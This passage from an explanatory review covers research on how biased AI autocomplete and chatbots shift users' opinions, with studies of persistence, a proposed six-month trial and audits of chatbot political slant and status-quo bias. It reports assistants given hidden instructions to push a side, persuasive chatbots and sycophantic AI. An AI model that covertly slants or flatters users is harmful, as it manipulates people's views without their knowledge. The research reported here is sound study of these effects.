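The 2023 study tested one topic and one old model, a thin basis for general claims. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, ran two more experiments with a team that included four of its five researchers. Science Advances published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The team preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think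 about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | Standardized tests in education | Death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Slant of the suggestions | In favour of the tests | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
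| Compared with | People writing alone, and people given the AI's arguments as a list | People writing alone, and each person's own opinion weeks earlier |
| Warnings about bias | None | Before or after writing |

The assistant's suggestions on the death penalty favored abolition. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI added the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

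In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the largest shift in the reading experiments, though the topics and control groups differ too much for a close comparison. In the second experiment, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while those who wrote alone didn't move. The second result is more convincing because it shows individuals changing their opinions and covers both liberal and conservative suggestions.

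According to Dolan, about 30% of participants accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. These participants chose to refuse the suggestions, so they weren't a random group. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused started out further from the assistant's position than the control group did, which would make their shift look smaller than it was. Self-selection therefore probably doesn't explain the shift.

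Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. So in the second experiment the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci had expected the early warning to help, because similar warnings have helped against misinformation, but neither warning reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

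The study could still have missed a small benefit from the warnings. If participants were split evenly between writing alone and using suggestions with no warning, an early warning or a late one, each group had about 275 people. With groups that small, a warning that reduced a half-point shift in opinion by a fifth would probably go undetected, while one that removed most of the shift would be obvious. The result contrasts with Epstein and Robertson's search-engine experiments, in which a detailed warning cut the effect of a biased ranking by almost two-thirds. A warned searcher can scroll down to other pages, but a writer gets one suggestion at a time, all from the same source. Other tests of warnings may show whether that difference matters.

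### New information

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments. Someone who has never connected the death penalty with the constitution learns something from the example above, and might reasonably change her mind.

In the first experiment, the researchers tested whether the AI's arguments alone explained the shift in opinion. Some participants read the arguments as a static list and then wrote their essays without autocomplete. Autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone, regardless of how they are presented, cannot account for the whole shift, though they may well account for some of it.

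The comparison does not separate the effect of writing from that of reading, because both groups wrote essays. Participants saw the list only once, at the start, and could skim it. The suggestions kept appearing when writers were looking for something to say, and the model fitted them to the sentence in progress. They may have had more influence simply because people read them more carefully. A stricter test would show people the same suggestions at the same pace as they watched somebody else write an essay. If the viewers' opinions shifted as much as the writer's, the act of writing would not explain the effect.

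Jakesch and colleagues make another argument against new information as the explanation for the change in opinion. They say good arguments should convince people gradually, but the posts in their experiment favored the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weaker evidence than the list, because accepting a single suggestion can make a post favor one side before the writer's opinion has changed.

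### Self-persuasion

People often come to believe what they have argued for, as Janis and King found with speakers in 1954. The best recent evidence is *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote either an essay against their own opinion or a neutral one. Those who argued against their own opinion ended up with significantly different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay.

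Arguments may be more persuasive when people come up with them themselves. *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) compared giving people arguments for a rule with asking them to produce their own. Both methods made people more likely to follow the rule, but only producing their own arguments led them to see it as more important. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of posters against drinking, lists some possible reasons: people choose the arguments they find most convincing, don't feel pushed, and are less inclined to correct for information they produced themselves.

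Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments weren't designed to show how writing changes an attitude, and named three candidates:

- Cognitive dissonance, in which the writer feels uncomfortable that her essay and her opinion disagree, and changes her opinion to match.
- Self-perception, in which she has no firm opinion and infers one from what she has written.
- Biased scanning, in which the arguments for one side are fresh in her memory when the survey asks what she thinks.

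Vaidis and colleagues' results count against the usual account of dissonance. It predicts a larger change when people freely choose to write the essay, because they can't blame anyone else for it, but reminding people that they had a choice made no significant difference. Self-perception has the same problem, since an essay written under orders is weak evidence of its author's opinions. Biased scanning doesn't depend on choice, so it fits the results best. However, *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* found that self-persuasion works better when people feel in control, and the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control.

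Applying this to autocomplete is a problem because the machine supplies the argument, but writers seem to supply a good deal themselves once a suggestion has introduced a subject. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in her post were about four times as high, and the odds that she wrote about it in her own words were 1.65 times as high.

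These figures probably overstate the influence, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun. A person who starts a sentence about bullying will see suggestions about bullying, but would have written about it anyway. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, so the assistant did affect their choice of topics.

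Self-persuasion can also explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, provided they restated the assistant's points in their own words. But people who argued back spent the session building a case against the assistant, so self-persuasion should have moved them away from its view or left them where they were. If researchers found that these people had also moved toward the assistant's view, self-persuasion couldn't be the whole explanation, and simply reading the suggestions would become a more likely one.

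### Mistaking a suggestion for one's own thought

A writer might also forget that an idea came from an AI and trust it as her own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that people lose track of where their ideas and sentences came from. In the study, 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

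People found it hardest to remember where an idea came from when the work was partly theirs and partly the chatbot's. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person did both. For example, if people were right about 95% of their unaided ideas, they would be right about only 49% of these. Someone who expands on an idea suggested by autocomplete is dividing the work in much the same way.

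Even so, forgetting the source probably doesn't explain why opinions shift during the task. The surveys came minutes after the writing, when people could still remember the grey text, and many who refused it had done so deliberately. Zindulka and colleagues also studied practical ideas and a separate chatbot, so their numbers may not apply to opinions and autocomplete. Forgetting the source would matter more later. A writer who learns a month afterward that the assistant was biased can't discount its arguments if she no longer knows which ones they were.

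### Objections to the experiments

All the assistants that shifted opinions in these experiments had hidden instructions to take a side. Ordinary assistants are much less one-sided, and many everyday suggestions, such as "See you on Thursday", don't take a side at all. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that the model suggested supported the intended view and 8% were balanced, so at most 6% opposed it. If an ordinary assistant favoured one side in 55 of 100 suggestions and the other in 45, its net lean would be 10 points, compared with about 80 in the experiment. If the effect on opinion shrank in proportion, it would fall from 0.22 to about 0.03, and a researcher would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to detect it.

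Jakesch and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-3 tended to drop its assigned opinion when the writer argued strongly for another. To stop this, they had to insert a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, an assistant may often reinforce what the writer already thinks.

Some evidence from ordinary tools points the other way. Google's autocomplete has produced slanted completions without any experimenter asking for them. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) used 20 of them from Spanish searches, including one meaning "Men suppress their feelings". Researchers selected these because they were biased, so they don't show how common such completions are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had 1,501 British adults give their views on political proposals,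 then had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write up those views. When asked to edit the text until it reflected their opinion, people changed it only 23% of the time, and usually made only small changes. People evidently let ordinary models word their opinions, and models can add a slant even when they edit a finished post, but neither fact shows that writers change their minds. For now, the experiments are better evidence about assistants that a company or government has deliberately biased, a scenario Naaman considers very plausible.

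A smaller worry is that the 2023 participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes of work, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions just to finish. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds produced more slanted posts, differing from the control group by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the difference was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes. Paid writers probably care less about their posts than people who write because they are angry about a law, so they may be easier to influence. But people with many emails to answer may also rush.

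It is harder to rule out that people answered the survey to match the essay they had just written. In 2023 the researchers didn't put the main question straight after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. In 2026 they hid the main question among questions on unrelated topics. Measuring opinions weeks beforehand shows that a person's answer changed, but not whether she changed it to avoid contradicting her essay. The people who accepted no suggestions are better evidence of a real change, though they too may have answered to match their essays.

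Neither study included a second survey some weeks later, apparently from a different research team, which would largely settle whether the change in opinion lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary and no greater than an advertisement might cause, although they warned that repeated use could have more effect. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That number may be right, but those people would have to hold the new opinion until polling day, and the experiments measured it only for a few minutes.

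## Whether shifts in one person last and add up

A reader whose opinion moves 2 points after one AI summary may move back within a week, or she may read another summary with the same slant and move a little further. Follow-up surveys suggest that most of the effect of one AI conversation usually fades within weeks or months, though some of it often remains. There is much less evidence on whether the effects of repeated exposure add up.

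### How small shifts could add up

Suppose each contact moves someone's opinion by $d$, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next contact. After one contact the shift is $d$. After two it is $d+rd$, because the new shift comes on top of what is left of the old one. After $n$ contacts it is

$$S_n=d\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})=d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is less than 1, $r^n$ shrinks toward zero and the total levels off at $d/(1-r)$. At that point each contact adds as much as has faded since the last one.

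The default history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested moved readers by 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. With $d=0.1$ and $r=0.5$, the total levels off at 0.2, which hardly matters. With $r=0.9$, it levels off at 1.0, a quarter of the length of the scale. It reaches nine-tenths of that after 22 contacts, or about five months of weekly contact, and the person's opinion changes little afterwards. The formula predicts a drift that continues for decades only if $r$ is extremely close to 1.

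The value of $r$ depends on the time between contacts and how fast people forget. The table gives the final total as a multiple of $d$, on the assumption that a shift fades at a steady rate.

| Share of a shift left after 30 days | One contact every 30 days | One contact a week | One contact a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 5.2 | 33 |
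| 80% | 5.0 | 20 | 135 |

Even if 99% of each shift fades within a month, daily contact builds up to a total shift seven times the effect of one contact. But contacts add up only if they bear on the same opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day may ask about labour law only twice a year, and then even the monthly column overstates the total. The daily column could apply to a broad slant, such as presenting every kind of regulation as a cost, if readers carry the impression from one subject to the next.

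### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every contact has the same effect. A second summary of the insurance law should move a reader less than the first, because much of the first summary's effect comes from information that she now already has. But repeated contact may also make people more receptive. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. The AI was helping them deal with misinformation, so they may have had good reason to agree more.

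It also assumes that there is no ceiling. A rating scale has an end, and an assistant will probably have less effect on a reader who already thinks much as it does. Suppose an assistant's slant puts it 20 points away from a reader's starting opinion, and each contact closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first contact moves her 2 points. With $r=0.9$ the simple formula predicts a total of 20 points, but in this version the total levels off at about 10.5. If the assistant is only 4 points away, the total is about 2. On this model, a mildly slanted assistant can't produce extreme opinions however often people use it. (Real readers see facts rather than a position on a scale, and a one-sided set of facts might take them further than the writer had gone.)

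Opposing sources reduce the total sharply. If a newspaper pushes the reader back by $e$ as often as the assistant pushes her forward, the total becomes $(d-e)/(1-r)$. With $d=0.1$, $e=0.08$ and $r=0.9$, the total is 0.2 instead of 1.0. Broockman and Kalla favor this kind of pushback as the explanation for why Fox viewers reverted after their month of CNN. Friends can also push back, or they can pass the slant on.

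The assumption that matters most for the accumulation view is that a shift keeps fading at the same rate. People may instead forget most of what they read within days and keep a little of it for good. Suppose 5% of each 0.1-point shift never fades. That adds 0.005 points per contact, which comes to a full point after 200 weekly contacts, or nearly four years, and would keep growing. A tiny permanent remainder would therefore shift beliefs more over the long run than a large effect that disappears within months. A survey one month after a conversation can't distinguish a permanent remainder from one that is fading slowly.

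### How framing fades in older experiments

Political scientists studied repetition and fading long before chatbots. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people different mixes of arguments about issues such as a plan to limit a city's growth. They found that how convincing and relevant people found a frame mattered more than how often they saw it, and that repeating a weak argument didn't make it strong. Later experiments with news stories also found that repetition doesn't reliably strengthen a framing effect, which casts doubt on the assumption that each contact adds another $d$.

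Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) compared the effects of competing frames presented together and days or weeks apart. When people met both frames together, the frames tended to cancel out. When the frames were separated, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated the arguments deliberately as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier.

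Television advertising shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with the Texas governor's campaign, which spent about $2 million on advertising and let them randomise when and how heavily its television ads ran in each area. Support for the governor rose strongly where the ads ran, but the effect was short-lived.

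If the latest frame has the most influence, an assistant has an advantage even without accumulation, because people often ask it questions when they are about to decide something. A voter who asks about the insurance law in the queue at the polling station has no time to forget the answer or hear the other side. But someone who reads an answer in order to make a decision may evaluate it as she reads, and then what she read in earlier months would influence her more.

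### What remains after a conversation with AI

The best-known election experiments with chatbots are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025). More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

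The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, people were 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than before (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). In Canada, the chatbot that argued for Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points (3.2 to 6.8). These chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the results show the effect of deliberate persuasion in one conversation rather than the effect of a slanted summary.

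Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again later. Bailey and Torres call the effects durable but don't give the share that remained. A third of the original 3.9 points would be 1.3 points, while a tenth would be about 0.4. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger project on political issues, roughly 40% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained a month later.

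Less of the shift seems to remain after several months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a September 2026 follow-up with everyone whom an AI or a human had tried to persuade. The AI's effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size but was still statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At that rate, a shift of 4 points shrinks to about half a point. In one of the studies, people had talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser about giving money to charity. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

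Sometimes almost all the effects of a conversation fade. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot claimed to belong to the other party but agreed with them, the gap between their feelings toward the two parties shrank by 5.3 points, compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. In a second survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of participants answered, almost every difference between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people whose chatbot claimed to share their party but disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 at first. None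 of the conversations noticeably changed participants' own position on the issue, even on the day they took place.

Kim and colleagues also presented their second survey as an unrelated study. This is a good precaution, because participants who recognise the researchers may repeat their earlier answers to be consistent, which can make an effect look more durable than it is.

Other experiments have found lasting effects. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on 1,968 people who talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers told the model to strengthen the person's view, weaken it, or discuss a nonpolitical topic. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen a view had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the prediction that flattering chatbots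 will harden everyone's opinions, though weak evidence, because it comes from a single conversation. The loss of confidence could make later conversations more effective, since Wu and colleagues found that people with weaker initial beliefs moved further.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, found that some of the attitude change from talking to a chatbot lasted for months. Participants talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about legal markets for kidneys and about free trade. The chatbot appealed to good consequences, moral duty or emotion, or told a story. Participants answered survey questions immediately afterwards and again after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, but with all four approaches combined,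 the change was still there at 18 weeks, possibly because combining the groups makes a small effect easier to detect. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If that is right, people can keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, which would make it harder for them to reconsider.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no sign that a persuasive chatbot's effect faded over two weeks. The difference between the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, on an index of proportional change in moral judgements, was 0.107 immediately and 0.128 two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and a rough 95% interval for the later difference runs from 0.004 to 0.252, so the effect could have doubled or almost vanished.

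The strongest evidence of a lasting change is about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had a chatbot respond to people's own reasons for believing a particular conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted when the effect on party feeling didn't because people encounter fresh reasons to dislike the other party in the news every evening, while little in ordinary life is likely to change someone's mind back once she has learned why a supposed clue about the moon landings is wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

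All of these effects came from conversations, most of them with a chatbot that was arguing for a position. A person who spends 20 seconds on a search summary pays less attention to it than they would to a conversation, and any effect on their beliefs probably lasts less well.

### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

A follow-up after a single conversation can't show whether the effects of several conversations add up. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project called Talk2AI, in which 770 Italian adults each talked to an AI system four times, a week apart, in spring 2025. Each person discussed the same topic every time, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They also kept the same model, assigned at random from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and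 a Mistral model.

Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position, then had a ten-exchange conversation with the AI. Afterwards, they rated on 100-point scales how strongly they still held their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the AI had seemed. They also imagined dividing 100 euros between themselves and a relevant charity.

People who rated their convictions highly after the first conversation rarely gave them a low rating in later weeks, and ratings typically moved by around 10 points in either direction from one week to the next. Yet many of the same people reported that the conversations had changed their opinion considerably, often scoring that question between 60 and 90. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that people can feel influenced by an AI without giving up their convictions. This is plausible, because someone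 can admire an argument without accepting it.

The models weren't obviously better at arguing than the participants. An automatic classifier found logical fallacies in 17% of the participants' messages and 14.5% of the models', though it worked from translations and will have made mistakes.

People who trusted AI more also reported more opinion change. This correlation is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title that AI persuades "only" susceptible people, but it isn't enough to establish that claim. The researchers didn't assign trust at random, and they relied on participants to report their own opinion change. People who trust chatbots may just be more willing to admit that one influenced them.

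Talk2AI is weaker evidence against accumulation than it appears, because of how it was designed. Participants rated their convictions after each of the four conversations but not before the first. If the first conversation had weakened a conviction by 10 points and the other three had held it there, the ratings would have shown no change. The stability analysis also sorted people into five bands, two of them about 30 points wide, so a person whose conviction fell by 2 points a week could easily stay in the same band for the whole month.

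The models had no side to argue, either. *Talk2AI*, a companion paper about the data (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), reports that hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the person's first message, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI by offering ready-made openings that asked for more detail, called its last message incorrect or asked whether it was sure. With both sides looking for mistakes, the conversations were closer to debates than to most people's chatbot use, and this may have made participants defend their views more firmly.

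The study is also limited by dropout and the lack of a comparison group. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 (29%) remained after quality checks. People who disliked talking to an AI may have left early. No group answered the questions without talking to an AI, so we can't know how stable convictions would have been without the conversations.

Still, the ratings are evidence against shifts adding up quickly. If conversations with an ordinary model had weakened people's convictions by 10 points a week, many participants would have dropped a band or two between the first week and the fourth, and few did. The ratings would barely have shown a drift of a point or two a week.

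### One lasting effect or many added together

Whether a shift lasts and whether repeated shifts add up are separate questions. Suppose three hypothetical people read a weekly summary that presents the insurance law as a burden, and each moves 3 points after the first one. Ana keeps the whole shift but learns nothing new from later summaries, so a year later she has still moved 3 points. Ben loses two-thirds of his shift every week and gains 3 points from each summary, so he levels off at 4.5 points. Carla keeps her whole shift and gains 3 points from each summary, so she has moved 30 points after ten weeks.

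If a researcher surveys them again after a single summary, Ana and Carla will look identical, and Ben will have mostly forgotten it. Yet by the end of the year, Ben will have moved further from where he started than Ana. Nearly all follow-ups to AI conversations survey people again after a single contact. They show that fading like Ben's is common, but they can't show whether anyone resembles Carla. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who had one contact with people who had many.

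Some trials do involve many conversations with an AI, but they measure other things. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers studied whether people came to prefer an AI for emotional support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. This design would also suit a study of political opinions well.

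As their titles indicate, both trials found that repeated use changed how people felt about turning to an AI or to another person. This is indirectly relevant to opinion. If using an assistant makes people rely on it more, they use it more often, so any shift in their views has less time to fade between uses. Using the assistant also replaces some conversations in which another person might have disagreed.

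*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers study long-term AI use. Randomised trials typically last weeks, partly because participants drop out. Studies of real chat records can cover much longer periods but can't establish cause, because users' lives and the news change at the same time. The longest trial it describes lasted 12 weeks and was about intimacy and how much people told a chatbot about themselves. No published trial seems to have randomly varied people's ordinary AI use over months and measured the effect on their political or social opinions.

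### An experiment that could settle the question

Such a trial could give people an assistant to use however they liked for six months and assign them at random to one of three groups. The first group would get the ordinary model. The second would get the same model with instructions to present each side of disputed issues. The third would use the ordinary model for one week and the balanced version after that. A separate team would survey participants' views on roughly 20 issues before the start, every month during the trial and three months after it ended, without mentioning AI.

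If people resemble Ana, those who had one week of the ordinary model will end up with the same opinions as those who had six months of it. If they resemble Ben, the gap between the ordinary and balanced groups will grow for a while, level off, and close after the trial ends. If they resemble Carla, the gap will still be growing in the sixth month and will remain after the trial ends. If no gap appears, that would count against the accumulation view, at least for that model and those issues.

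The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. If ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires about 3,100 people in each group. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could reduce that to about 1,100, if initial and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8. To end with 1,100 people per group, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,350 per group if dropout were similar to that of Kim and colleagues, and about 3,800 if it were similar to Talk2AI's.

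Comparing an ordinary model with a balanced one also avoids an ethical problem, because nobody gets a more slanted assistant than they would have used anyway. However, the trial can test only the bias the ordinary model already has. If that model leans left on rents and right on policing, its effects could cancel out in an overall score, so the researchers would have to use its answers to predict the direction of the effect on each issue beforehand. They would also need to save the answers as people received them, since the company might replace the model during the trial.

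## Which way AI systems push opinion

Recent audits have found that most major chatbots lean left on political questions, favor existing policies and often back down when a user disagrees. These tendencies affect public opinion in different ways and can partly cancel out. Ordinary chatbots have also been roughly as effective as search engines at teaching people accurate facts, though people disagree about whether a shift toward expert opinion is as harmless as it sounds.

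### Why direction decides the total

Suppose half the public rates the insurance law at 40 out of 100, the other half rates it at 60, and AI answers move every reader by 2 points. The outcome depends on which way each reader moves.

| Direction of the answers | Critics, from 40 | Supporters, from 60 | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 40 on average | 60 on average | 50 | 20 |
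| Toward the law for everyone | 42 | 62 | 52 | 20 |
| Toward each user's own side | 38 | 62 | 50 | 24 |
| Toward a shared middle | 42 | 58 | 50 | 16 |

A real system can do several of these things at once. If $x_i$ is a person's opinion and $\bar{x}$ is the average opinion, a simple model of the change in that person is

$$\Delta_i=s+m(x_i-\bar{x})+\varepsilon_i$$

where $s$ is a push that everyone receives, $m$ is the amount of mirroring and $\varepsilon_i$ is random. Averaged over many people, only $s$ remains. The gap between the two camps is multiplied by $1+m$, so it grows if answers mirror the user and shrinks if $m$ is negative.

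Pushes in random directions cancel out in a population's average opinion but not in each person's opinion. Someone who received 100 such pushes of 2 points each, none of which faded, would typically end up about 20 points from where she started, while the average opinion of a million such people would hardly move.

Mistakes about voting rules are probably close to random in this sense. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven AI products in which 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in October were outdated or inaccurate. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but it gives them no reason to prefer either party.

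### How researchers measure slant

The easiest way to test a model's political leanings is to give it a political questionnaire. A Danish team did this in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). It asked several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, to take positions on statements from the tests that match Danish voters with candidates.

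Questionnaires make models choose from fixed options, which users seldom ask them to do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely, and that rewording a statement could also change the answer. When Brookings gave two quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer. A score that ignores refusals covers only the questions on which a model was least cautious.

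The wording of a test can also make a model appear to have an ideology. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests with moral dilemmas in which models had a yes–no bias that people don't share. A model that tends to answer no might reject both "Should delivery companies have to insure their riders?" and "Should they be free to leave riders uninsured?" Its apparent position would then depend on which question the test included.

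Some researchers compare a model's usual answers with those it gives when asked to play a typical liberal or conservative. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, warn that such personas can introduce framing effects, and test models topic by topic without personas. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, use role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares the environmental attitudes of 31 models with survey answers from people in Germany.

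Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, and two co-authors asked users to judge the slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. Because both parties agreed, this is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But users can judge only the text they see, and much of emphasis framing consists of leaving things out.

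None of these methods measures how an answer affects its reader. The neutral model in Fisher and colleagues' experiment avoided most questions on a political quiz, yet people who discussed some topics with it still shifted in the liberal direction. A model can decline to say whether it supports the insurance law and then list five arguments for the law and two against.

### The lean to the left

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a comparison of which side's arguments six AI systems presented. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, leaned left more often than not, despite their conservative image. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of cases. Business Today's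 *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) adds that Claude showed some political bias.

This is better evidence than a quiz score because it concerns the content people would read. It also suggests that competition between companies does little to cancel the slant, since most competitors lean the same way. Counting sides has a weakness, though, because presenting both sides is a sensible standard for disputes about values but can mislead on questions of fact where one side is wrong.

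Other audits count slant together with other faults. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. A combined figure like this can't show which way the answers would move readers, or whether they would move them at all.

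The audits provide much stronger evidence that AI systems lean in the same direction than that this lean changes readers' opinions. The best estimate of how an unrequested slant affects readers still comes from the experiment by Shu and colleagues, in which the default summaries left readers about 2.5 points out of 100 more liberal than Wikipedia did.

### A preference for existing policies

Some shared slants have no fixed political side. Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo asked chatbots about conflicts between cutting emissions and other goals, such as protecting wildlife. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would sacrifice 1% of their emissions cuts. The chatbot advises against the requirement. When the pause is already the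 policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented every plan once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. The odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) misleadingly reports this as "7.5 times more likely", though 70% is only about twice 34%.

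Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so they all seem to share the preference. Its cause is less clear. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answered no both times, so a general habit of answering no could produce the same pattern as a real preference for the status quo.

With the insurance law, this slant would work against the riders before parliament votes and in their favour afterwards. If it moved users, it would slow political change in every direction and protect whoever won last. Nobody has measured that effect on users. Caution about change is often sensible, but Wynes objects to the slant because a low-carbon transition requires rapid change. He also found that in almost every region, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them, perhaps because the training data were out of date.

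### Partisan sites as sources

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a slant from the pages it finds, even if neither its training nor its instructions favour a side. The most studied sources of this slant are "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Two analysts from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported an audit of these sites in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their results at length.

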